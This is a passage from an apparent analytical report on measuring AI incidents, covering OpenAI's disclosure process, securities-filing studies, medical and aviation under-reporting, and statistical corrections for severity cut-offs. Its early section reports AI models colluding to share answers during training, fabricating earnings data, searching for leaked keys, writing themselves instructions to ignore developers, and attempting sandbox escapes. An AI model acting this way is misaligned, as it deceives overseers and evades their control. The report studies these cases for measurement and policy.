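- **Larger investigation:** OpenAI takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves third parties.

Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them. Security or legal obligations can delay disclosure of the details on any track.

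The process should increase the share of incidents that OpenAI discloses, so 16 September marks a break in any series of its incidents. Disclosure still depends on whether an employee notices and flags the behaviour and on what the reviewers decide, so a change of reviewers could change the count. OpenAI says that it leans towards disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with others.

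Incidents that affect other companies follow the slowest track, so they will take longer to appear in the figures. They are probably also more serious on average than incidents that stay inside OpenAI, so the latest few months may look milder than they were.

### Six incidents and tens of thousands

OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with the new process. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers during training. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures.

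Even the count of six depends on how OpenAI grouped events. One incident consists of 27 summaries in which an unreleased model left itself instructions, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. Another consists of two uploads to public file-hosting sites, one in October and one in January. Counting each summary and upload separately would give at least 33 events.

Ten days later Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. It is tempting to set the six against this figure and conclude that OpenAI had disclosed a tiny fraction of its incidents. The comparison does not work, for several reasons:

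- **The figures cover different organisations.** The six incidents are OpenAI's, while the larger figure also covers Anthropic.
- **The larger figure includes adversarial tests.** Some of these cases come from red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
- **It includes failed attempts.** A model that tried to get past a safeguard and could not still counts.
- **Most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm.** They qualify because outside evaluators would find the behaviour problematic, which is a much lower bar than any of the reporting laws sets.
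- **The unit is unclear.** Mills relies on unnamed sources and gives no breakdown, so one case could be a single test run or a long episode involving many agents.

The volume of testing could explain much of the total. Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not complete the task any other way. AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. At that rate, 400,000 runs would produce 6,000 attempts. But the 1.5% rate is specific to that test and doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

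Better monitoring also raises the count, because the company records a larger share of the misbehaviour. This may be happening at OpenAI. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the recent incidents reflect both faster-than-expected progress in model capabilities and weaknesses in the company's controls. OpenAI said it previously lacked sufficient controls to catch such behaviour. As those controls improve, the company should expect to find more incidents even if its models behave better.

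Mills also reports that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September. A pause reduces exposure, so a drop in incidents during it would be weak evidence of a change in the models.

A company's incident count is much more useful when the company also reports the number of runs, the share that were adversarial tests, and the share it monitored. An analyst should ask for both the date each incident occurred and the date it was discovered, because a company that searches its old logs can find a year's worth of incidents in a week.

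### Why companies keep quiet

McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording AI harms at all. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared collection, but eight years later few do.

Anyone who sues for damages has to show a harm, and a company's own log of harms could provide the evidence. The plaintiff's lawyers could obtain the log during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. This legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits waiting on the result. McGregor bases his argument on conversations with companies and governments and doesn't estimate how many incidents go unrecorded.

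If the argument is right, some missing incidents will be hard to estimate, because a disclosure rule can reveal a company's private records but not harms that nobody wrote down. However, companies often keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. An auditor could check a random sample of these to estimate what proportion describe incidents.

The risk of regulatory action gives companies another reason to be cautious about reporting. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that a report under Article 73 can lead to measures such as a product recall, which authorities can order within seven days. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

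When disclosure is voluntary, companies can also benefit from withholding information because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, those that volunteer it attract more scrutiny. A ranking of AI companies by disclosed incidents could therefore put the most open company at the bottom.

### What companies tell investors

Researchers can use US securities filings to measure how often companies publicise AI incidents. Companies registered with the SEC, the US markets regulator, must disclose material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Two studies from autumn 2026 compare these companies' filings with incident databases. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) looks for mentions of each incident in the following year's filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check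 whether filings named the relevant type of risk before and after each incident.

| | Chincholikar and Chawla | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents studied | 307 | 1,901 |
| Source of incidents | AIID | AIID, AIAAIC and OECD AIM |
| Filings checked | The 12 months after the incident | Filings in force before the incident and the next ones after it |
| What counts as a match | The event, or a legal consequence of it | The type of risk, out of 24 types |
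| Company identified the incident itself | 4 (1.3%) | 33 (1.7%) |
| No match | 300 (97.7%) | 950 (50%) |

The percentages in the last row differ because the two studies use different tests for disclosure. Chincholikar and Chawla found general language about AI risk alongside 278 of their 307 incidents but did not count it as disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a general warning if it named the right type of risk. The two studies nearly agree on the narrower question of how often a company reports an incident itself, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they did not both use the AIID.

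Both studies start from events that had already become public, so neither 1.3% nor 1.7% is the share of all AI incidents at these companies that was reported. The studies also exclude most private companies, which file no such reports. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Companies seem to disclose incidents based more on financial cost and legal consequences than on harm. The few substantive disclosures that Chincholikar and Chawla found mostly involve financial losses and formal legal action. They include losses of about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Companies substantively disclosed only two of the 42 most severe incidents. However, the whole sample contains only seven such disclosures, so the study could easily have missed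 a real effect of severity. A missing disclosure also doesn't show that a company broke the law, because an incident that seriously harms people can still be immaterial to investors.

Company size affects the threshold too. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a company as large as Alphabet may be too small to concern its investors. The same harm could be material at a much smaller company and appear in its filings.

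The type of harm matters more. Companies named the relevant risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. People rarely have grounds to sue over a harm that falls on everyone, so it may never cost the company anything.

The same study shows how a changing threshold can inflate a trend. Incidents with a disclosed risk type rose 250%, from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 a quarter in the first half of 2026. Those with an undisclosed risk type stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, so the total only about doubled. The extra growth came from companies adding AI risks to their filings after the release of ChatGPT. Someone who had only the disclosed incidents would have mistaken this extra growth for an increase in harm.

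### Lower thresholds and near misses

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, not through the reporting laws. Arnold and Llerena add that a law limited to mass harm covers events governments would have heard of anyway. They also object to requiring a report only after a company has established deception or increased risk, because reports are supposed to help investigators discover these.

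Lower thresholds would also produce better statistics. If a law captures an average of one incident a year, about 37% of years will have none by chance alone, and it would take a long time to see a trend. If it captures an average of 400 near misses a year, the typical random variation is about 20, or 5%. But near misses are a good guide to danger only if they rise and fall with harm. A new safeguard that stops attacks at the last moment turns harms into near misses, so the number of near misses can rise as AI becomes safer.

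In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, but it defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but probably not the wiki. McGregor describes a bill introduced in Congress in June, H.R. 9333, that would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting.

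One objection to lower thresholds is that they burden companies. Latham & Watkins describe the Commission's draft reporting form as extensive and the deadlines as short. Filling in the form also takes engineers away from fixing the fault. Arnold and Llerena would address this by reserving fast reports for emergencies and letting companies send periodic summaries of everything else.

Noise is a more serious problem. A regulator that received tens of thousands of reports, most of them about failed attempts in tests, could overlook the few that mattered. Gomez and colleagues find a related difficulty with psychological harm from chatbots. Such harm is always happening somewhere, so if any case triggered an alert, the alert would always be on and would be useless. They propose setting a baseline and issuing an alert when the rate, severity or distribution of harm departs from it, as banks do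 with fraud losses. Companies would have to agree on categories of harm, which they have not yet done.

Securities law provides some evidence that broader disclosure can make each report less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures were once associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

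Lower thresholds could also make companies less candid. If every near miss might reach a regulator or a jury, staff have a reason to log fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect when a duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessment, because the company can avoid the duty by assessing less thoroughly. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to protect companies that report early and honestly, much as aviation relies on confidential reporting. Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI. A regulator's promise would also do little to protect companies from the lawsuits McGregor describes, unless legislators extended the protection to the courts.

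Burden and noise depend mostly on how the reporting system is designed, and short, standardised summaries of near misses would reduce both. The loss of candour is harder to prevent. It is also harder to detect in rate estimates, because a company that stops logging near misses looks the same as one that has stopped having them. Whatever threshold a regulator chooses, it should keep publishing the number of incidents that meet the old definition, with newly reportable events in a separate column. Otherwise, the newly reportable events will look like a surge in harm in the first year under the new rule.

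## Estimating the reported share: evidence from medicine and aviation

Doctors, hospitals and pilots have filed voluntary safety reports for decades, and researchers have often checked how many events go unreported. They usually search thoroughly for every event in a limited group of people, then calculate what fraction reached the reporting system. The measured fractions range from under 1% to 100%, depending on the kind of event, who would have to report it and how much attention it was getting.

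### Vaccine reactions

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) takes reports of health problems after vaccination from doctors, manufacturers and the public. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, measured its reported share with a simple ratio:

reported share = reports per dose ÷ actual events per dose

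Miller, McNeil and colleagues recount in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that the system had received reports of 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. These estimates used actual rates from controlled studies.

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 for two severe reactions, anaphylaxis (a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS), in which the immune system attacks the nerves. They took the actual rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of healthcare organisations that links the vaccination records of about 9 million members to their later diagnoses. The table gives some of the results. For anaphylaxis, the last column is the Datalink rate multiplied by the number of doses.

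| Reaction and vaccine | Datalink rate per million doses | VAERS rate per million doses | Reported share | Datalink cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, seasonal flu | 1.53 | 0.2 | 13% | 17 |
| Anaphylaxis, MMR | 5.14 | 1.31 | 25% | 3 |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 H1N1 pandemic flu | 2.11 | 1.6 | 76% | 3 |
| GBS, 2012–13 seasonal flu | 4.94 | 0.59 | 12% | 14 |
| GBS, 2009 H1N1 pandemic flu | 6.08 | 1.33 | 22% | 9 |
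| GBS, human papillomavirus (HPV) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 64% | 1 |

Some of these percentages are very uncertain because the Datalink rates are based on so few cases. There were only three cases of anaphylaxis after the H1N1 vaccine, so the 95% interval for the reported share runs from about 26% upwards. The interval for the seasonal flu vaccine is about 8% to 22%, which doesn't overlap with the H1N1 interval, so reporting was probably more complete for the H1N1 vaccine. The 64% for the HPV vaccine is based on a single case and is almost useless as an estimate.

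Publicity probably contributed to the high H1N1 figure. During the pandemic, officials printed information about VAERS on vaccination cards, and each state had a coordinator who encouraged reporting. But the reported share for GBS after the H1N1 vaccine was only 22%, even though CDC also worked with the American Academy of Neurology to promote reports of GBS.

The reported share also depends on who reports. Among men aged 17 to 44 who received the H1N1 vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports of GBS per million in the US military and 0.93 per million among civilians. Compared with the same Datalink rate, these rates imply reported shares of 55% and 15%. Miller and colleagues suggest that military reporting policy may explain the higher share, but the two VAERS rates are based on only five and eight reports.

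They also suggest that VAERS misses so many cases of GBS because the neurologists and intensive-care doctors who treat the syndrome rarely give vaccines and may not know that a patient had one. A psychiatrist who treats a suicidal patient may likewise never learn that the patient had been talking to a chatbot.

Voluntary reports can come close to complete when enough people are watching for side effects, and few medical products have had as many people watching as the COVID-19 vaccines. *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines* estimated rates of anaphylaxis from two large reporting databases and found good agreement with population-based data.

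### Drug reactions

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected studies that compared voluntary reports with a more intensive search in the same hospitals or general practices. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, so the reported share was about 6%. In five studies of general practice, the median reported share was 5% for all reactions and 20% for serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 5% even for serious reactions.

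Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national reporting programme received 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years. At a single Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. Staff at a centre that studies such reactions probably know how to recognise and report them, so its figure is weak evidence about other hospitals.

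### Harm in hospitals

Researchers can check hospitals' own incident reporting systems against patients' medical records. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, did this for 795 patients at three US hospitals. Reviewers looked for clues that something had gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote, and then investigated. All the detection methods together found 393 harmful events, and the voluntary reporting systems had captured four of them, or 1%.

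The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had nurses and doctors review the records of a national sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The reviewers found 302 harmful events, and HHS OIG asked the hospitals which ones their reporting systems had captured. According to its report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or 14%. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because two years had passed since the events and some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports.

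Severity made no detectable difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability (11%). Reporting varied far more by type of event. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections.

Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen in a moment and are visible to anyone present. Catheter infections develop over days, and staff are used to seeing them. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG that staff probably hadn't regarded 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but hadn't this time.

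These results help explain why severity has a strong effect on reporting in some studies and none in others. Paralysis after a polio vaccine is both severe and easy to recognise as a possible vaccine injury. Fatal bleeding in an elderly patient on blood thinners is just as severe, but staff may attribute it to the illness or consider it an accepted risk of the treatment. A single reported share for "severe AI harms" would hide similar differences in how easily harms are recognised. A driverless car hitting someone is easy to recognise as an incident, as a fall is, while a delusion that grows over months of conversations with a chatbot is harder to recognise, as an infection is.

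Legal duties don't guarantee reports either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 15 events that hospitals knew about and had to report to the federal government or their state. Hospitals had reported five. States had received reports of only one of the eight events that hospitals had to report to them, and two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. Some staff had wrongly concluded that an event didn't meet the reporting criteria, and others couldn't tell whether anyone had reported it. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason not to assume full compliance with the AI reporting laws.

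Even falls go unreported in some settings. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among Medicare residents. A reported share measured in one setting may not hold in another, even for the same harm.

### How the reported share changes over time

HHS OIG's two hospital studies, ten years apart, show how far recorded harm can drift from actual harm.

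| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients reviewed | 780 | 770 |
| Harmful events found in the records | 302 | 299 |
| Harmful events per 100 patients | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| Share of events that hospitals had captured | 14% | 35% |
| Captured events per 100 patients | 5.3 | 13.7 |

The harm rate barely changed, but captured events per patient rose by a factor of 2.6. Anyone who relied on the hospitals' own systems would have concluded that patient safety had become much worse. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the later study counted events captured by other surveillance systems as well as by incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16% of the events. If they had captured all of those, the increase would be even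 larger.

Drug safety researchers have looked for more regular patterns, the best known of which is the Weber effect, named after a researcher who studied British reports on anti-inflammatory drugs in the 1980s. Reports about a new drug are supposed to climb until about the end of its second year on the market and then decline, even if the drug is as risky as before. Doctors are alert to problems with an unfamiliar drug, and they stop reporting reactions once they are well known.

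Later tests often failed to find the pattern. *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (Hoffman et al., 2014) examined 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow it. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of European reports on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found it for one, nusinersen. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of the second year and then fell by about 16% a year, while reports on risdiplam were still rising. Even the decline for nusinersen has several possible explanations, including that some patients had switched to another drug.

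Analysts should therefore not apply a standard launch correction to AI incidents. If reports about a new chatbot peak and then decline, the novelty may have worn off, users may have left, or the developer may have fixed something. Usage figures and release notes would help separate these explanations.

Stimulated reporting has better support, as the H1N1 figures suggest, although its size varies. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* distinguishes the notoriety effect, in which reports of a newly identified reaction increase, from the spillover effect, in which reports also increase for similar drugs. After a safety alert about one chatbot and self-harm, an analyst should expect more reports about that chatbot and probably about its rivals. Comparing that chatbot with its rivals would then remove only part of the distortion.

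### Why aviation reports cannot give rates

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The system excludes accidents, so nearly all the reports describe near misses, mistakes and hazards.

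NASA warns users that the number of reports on a topic does not show how common the problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and people differ in whether they know about the reporting system and how willing they are to use it, so the reports are not a random sample of events. If pilots send in 800 reports of flying at the wrong altitude in one year, we can conclude only that there were at least about 800 such events.

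The offer of leniency also affects which violations get reported. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a violation has a stronger reason to file a report than one who is sure that nobody noticed. Better radar could therefore produce more reports without any change in how pilots fly. The scheme also excludes accidents, so if a kind of near miss started to end in collisions, those cases would be missing from the data.

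More reports can also be a sign of better safety management. Staff report more when they trust that nobody will punish them and that someone will act on what they say. An airline that disciplined pilots for honest mistakes would receive fewer reports and learn less about its hazards. Administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed recognised that a rise in a hospital's reports of one kind of event could mean more harm or better reporting.

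Comparing the mix of reports with a measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report can help show whether errors or reporting has increased. If reports of minor errors double while crashes per flight hold steady, better reporting is the more likely explanation. An AI company might similarly run a fixed set of automated checks on a random sample of conversations, in the same way each month.

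### Comparing proportions when exposure is unknown

Drug safety regulators often have thousands of reports but no reliable figure for how many people took each drug. They use disproportionality analysis, which needs no exposure data, to check whether one type of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

Suppose that a database holds 1,000 reports about chatbots, 100 of them about chatbot A. All the figures are invented.

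| | Self-harm | All other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 60 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 800 |

For chatbot A, the odds that a report concerns self-harm are 40 to 60. For the other chatbots they are 100 to 800. The reporting odds ratio is one divided by the other:

(40 × 800) / (60 × 100) = 5.3

To allow for chance, analysts take the logarithm of the ratio and add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/60 + 1/100 + 1/800). Converting back gives a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 8.4. A related measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares percentages instead of odds. Self-harm makes up 40% of the reports about chatbot A and 11% of the rest, so this ratio is 3.6. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) uses a common rule that counts a result as a signal if the proportional reporting ratio is at least 2, the chi-squared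 value is at least 4, and there are at least three reports. Chatbot A easily meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared value of about 60.

The method works because several unknowns cancel out. Each number in the table is exposure × incident rate × reported share, by the count identity. Exposure is the same for both harms in a row, so it cancels out of the odds. If people report everything about chatbot A twice as often because it is famous, that factor cancels too. A general tendency to report self-harm more often than other harms also cancels, provided it is equally strong for every chatbot.

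This leaves a comparison between types of harm. A ratio of 5.3 means that self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about chatbot A, not that its users are 5.3 times as likely to harm themselves.

Publicity can create a false signal when it increases reporting only for one harm involving one product. Suppose a widely covered lawsuit against the maker of chatbot A doubled the reporting of self-harm involving that chatbot and nothing else. Without the lawsuit, there would have been 20 such reports instead of 40, and the ratio would have been 2.7. If the lawsuit had increased reporting by a factor of 5.3, it would account for the entire difference.

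Changes in the other cells of the table can also make the ratio misleading. Suppose chatbot A once had 300 reports of other harms, and its developer fixed most of the faults behind them, leaving 60. The ratio would have risen from 1.1 to 5.3 with no change in self-harm, making the product look more suspicious although it had become safer. The opposite error is masking, in which reports about another product hide a signal. If a scandal at a rival raised the self-harm reports in the bottom row from 100 to 300, the ratio for chatbot A would drop from 5.3 to 1.8.

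Analysts can look for these errors by recalculating the ratio with only the reports filed before the publicity began, and by leaving out one rival at a time. They should also remove duplicates, in AI incident databases as well as in drug reports. *Posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome across 22 VEGF-pathway inhibitors*, a study of drug reports, kept only the latest version of each case.

Running several versions of the method on the same reports is a weaker check. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* applied four measures to VAERS, and 26 vaccines passed all four. But each measure is calculated from the same two-by-two table, so a burst of publicity would distort them all.

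For AI, the method is best suited to deciding what to investigate first. It could show that privacy breaches are unusually common among the reports about one company's products. But it needs records that name the product, and many AIID records do not identify even the developer. If most of those records involve scams, excluding them would make fraud look rarer than it is for the companies whose systems were used.

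### AI medical devices in the FDA's reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, including some AI products, in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, so the rules cover some near misses.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports. If the maker of the microbe system stopped reporting, the count would fall by a third. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but that is hard to reconcile with its own table, in which the four largest product groups account for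 82%.

A device can have many reports without being dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the two manufacturers may be more diligent than others, and nobody knows how often each device is used. Some glucose monitor reports describe user errors, such as an expired test strip. The only two reports classed as deaths both concern users of the glucose monitor, and there was no indication that the device was involved in either death. MAUDE can therefore contain too many reports of some harms and too few of others.

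The reports also lack basic facts. None gives the location of the event, 32% have no date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 73% do not show whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43%). To put these incidents in chronological order, an analyst would have to drop almost a third of them or guess their dates.

The larger gap in reporting is failures that no single case can reveal. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The estimates are badly wrong, but no single result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy, so nobody would have a reason to file a report. The same applies when a device slowly becomes less accurate because its patients have changed.

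*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on what MAUDE misses. A search for reports on 903 AI devices found at least one for 52, or 6%. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, but only 14 of these had a report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries.

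The 14 out of 43 is not strictly a reported share, because a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests and recall a device before the fault affects a patient, leaving no incident to report. The researchers also matched records by device and manufacturer names, which can miss some. Still, two thirds of the devices with a problem serious enough for a recall had no matching record in MAUDE, the FDA's main database of device problems, so an empty record there is poor evidence that an AI device is safe.

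### Applying the medical evidence to AI

Researchers could in principle use Rosenthal and Chen's ratio for AI. They would need a group of users whose incidents they can count thoroughly, as the Datalink allows for vaccinated patients. Auditing a random sample of a company's conversations could provide such a count. The medical percentages do not apply to AI, because they differ so much between kinds of harm and between settings.

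One obstacle is that AI harms have no standard diagnosis. Doctors have agreed definitions of anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, and researchers can check whether a reaction began within two days or 42 days of a dose. There is no agreed definition of a harmful conversation, and no accepted period within which a later suicide attempt counts as related. If an audit counts every reply that failed to discourage self-harm while a database counts only injuries, dividing one count by the other does not give the reported share. The auditors must either apply the database's definition or relabel a sample of its entries using their own.

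AI also usually has no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the dose, sees the patient again, and has a professional duty to consider side effects. Most people start using a chatbot on their own, and nobody is responsible for noticing any harm that follows. That probably pushes the reported share for chatbot harms towards the bottom of the medical range, except where a death or a lawsuit draws attention. Harms from AI tools that professionals supervise, such as diagnostic software in a hospital, may be reported somewhat more often, though the MAUDE figures are not encouraging.

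AI systems change far faster than drugs. Miller and colleagues could compare VAERS reports from 2006 to 2016 with Datalink rates from 2009 to 2011 because the MMR vaccine changes little from year to year. A chatbot may change every month, so a reference rate can be out of date before publication. A reported share may stay accurate longer than an incident rate, since it depends more on users and journalists than on the model. But the hospital figures show that it can more than double in ten years, and a new reporting button or a famous court case could change it much faster. The audit and the incident reports therefore need to cover the same months and, where the records allow, the same version of the system.

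## Correcting for a severity cut-off

If a source with a severity cut-off gives the size of each harm, an analyst can fit a curve to the severities above the cut-off and extend it below to estimate how many smaller incidents are missing.

### The truncated likelihood

Let u be the cut-off, f(x) the density of severity x among all incidents, and F(u) the share of incidents below the cut-off. The recorded incidents make up a share 1 − F(u) of the total, so the density of severity among them is

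f(x) ÷ (1 − F(u)), for x above u

The division makes the density add up to one over the range that the source can record. Multiplying these terms together, one for each recorded incident, gives the truncated likelihood, and the analyst chooses the curve that makes it as large as possible. The estimated total is then

estimated total = recorded count ÷ (1 − F(u))

If the fitted curve puts 20% of incidents above the cut-off and 100 were recorded, the estimated total is 500. When the cut-off has changed over time, each incident needs the value of u that applied when the source recorded it.

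Leaving out the division causes serious errors, because the model is then fitted as if the recorded incidents were the only ones that occurred. Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, call this the naive model and work out its errors for bank losses that follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the median loss is $20,000, the logarithm of losses has a standard deviation of 2, and a bank records only losses above the median. By their formulas, the naive model puts the median at about $99,000. It puts the loss that only one case in a thousand exceeds at $4.1 million, when the true figure is $9.7 million. The naive model therefore overstates typical losses, understates extreme ones, and includes only half of all losses in its count.

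Luo and colleagues also test a shifted model, which treats the cut-off as the smallest possible loss. It still undercounts losses and usually overstates their severity. Both shortcuts tend to produce smaller standard errors than the correct method, so an analyst who picks the model with the smallest standard errors may well pick a wrong one.

Luo and colleagues warn that even the correct method can give unstable or unrealistic estimates when the cut-off is high, and they consider it impractical to fit a distribution if more than 60% of the losses are missing. A register of AI harms with a high legal threshold would probably omit far more than that.

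### A worked example with a Pareto curve

The Pareto distribution, also called a power law, is often used to model harms that range from trivial to enormous. Among incidents above a cut-off u, the share larger than x is (u/x)^α. The tail exponent α describes how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. With an exponent of 1, incidents above $1 million are a tenth as common as incidents above $100,000.

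For this distribution the truncated likelihood has a simple solution. The density above the cut-off is αu^α ÷ x^(α+1), and the likelihood is largest when

α = n ÷ (sum of ln(x/u) over the n recorded incidents)

The standard error is about α ÷ √n.

Suppose a register holds 100 AI-assisted frauds, all with losses above a cut-off of $100,000, and the natural logarithms of loss ÷ cut-off add up to 100. The estimated exponent α is then 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1. The estimated number of frauds above any lower limit is 100 × (cut-off ÷ lower limit)^α, which for a limit of $10,000 is 100 × 10 = 1,000. The 95% range for α is about 0.8 to 1.2, which gives about 630 to 1,580 frauds.

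| Losses above | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $50,000 | 174 | 200 | 230 |
| $10,000 | 631 | 1,000 | 1,585 |
| $1,000 | 3,981 | 10,000 | 25,119 |

The range widens quickly as the lower limit drops. It is also slightly too narrow because it leaves out chance variation in the count of 100. Including that variation widens the range for frauds above $10,000 to about 600 to 1,650.

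The estimate always needs a stated lower limit on severity. Under a Pareto curve, the estimated count keeps rising as that limit falls towards zero, so "the total number of AI frauds" is undefined without a minimum fraud size.

If the analyst had treated the register as complete down to $10,000, the fitted exponent would have been 0.30. Frauds above $100,000 would then seem half as common as frauds above $10,000, when they are really a tenth as common. Like the naive lognormal fit, this curve would undercount incidents, but it would predict too many huge frauds instead of too few.

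When the exponent is 1, halving the cut-off doubles the count. Two registers with cut-offs of $50,000 and $100,000 could therefore list 200 and 100 frauds for the same country and year, and both be correct.

A drop in severity can look like a drop in frequency. Suppose banks learn to stop fraudulent transfers sooner, so that every fraud costs half as much. Only frauds that would have cost more than $200,000 before now pass $100,000, and there are 50 of them. The count has halved, although the fraudsters succeeded as often as ever. The severities in the register don't show why, because a Pareto curve has the same shape at every scale, so the median recorded loss is $200,000 both before and after the change.

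Inflation increases the number of frauds that a register with a fixed dollar threshold records. If prices rise by 3% a year for ten years, they rise by 34% in total, and the register records 34% more frauds. An analyst can remove this error by converting every loss to constant prices and then applying the highest real threshold of the period to every year.

### The assumption about small incidents

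The whole correction depends on the assumption that smaller incidents follow the same curve as the recorded ones, which the recorded data cannot test.

*Using Power Laws to Estimate Conflict Size* (Friedman, 2014) shows how much correcting for a severity cut-off can change a total. Friedman collected records of 2,537 fights between Native American and US forces from 1776 to 1890. Native American casualties (people killed, captured or mortally wounded) followed a power law in fights with at least 20 of them, with a tail exponent of about 1.2. Below 20, the records contained far fewer fights than the curve predicted. For example, they included 166 fights with a single Native American casualty, while the curve predicted 12,111. Filling in the missing fights raised the estimated total of Native American casualties from 25,643 to 53,361.

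A lognormal curve fitted the larger fights just as well, with no statistically significant difference between the two fits (p = 0.93), but it implied only 36,892 casualties, 31% fewer than the first curve. The estimated number of fights would probably drop by more than 31%, since the two curves differ most for the smallest fights. Estimates of total harm are usually safer than estimates of the number of incidents, because small incidents, whose number is uncertain, contribute less to total harm.

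The choice of curve matters less when the gap is small. US casualties were better documented, and the power law held down to fights with four US casualties. Switching to the lognormal curve changed the US total by only 3%.

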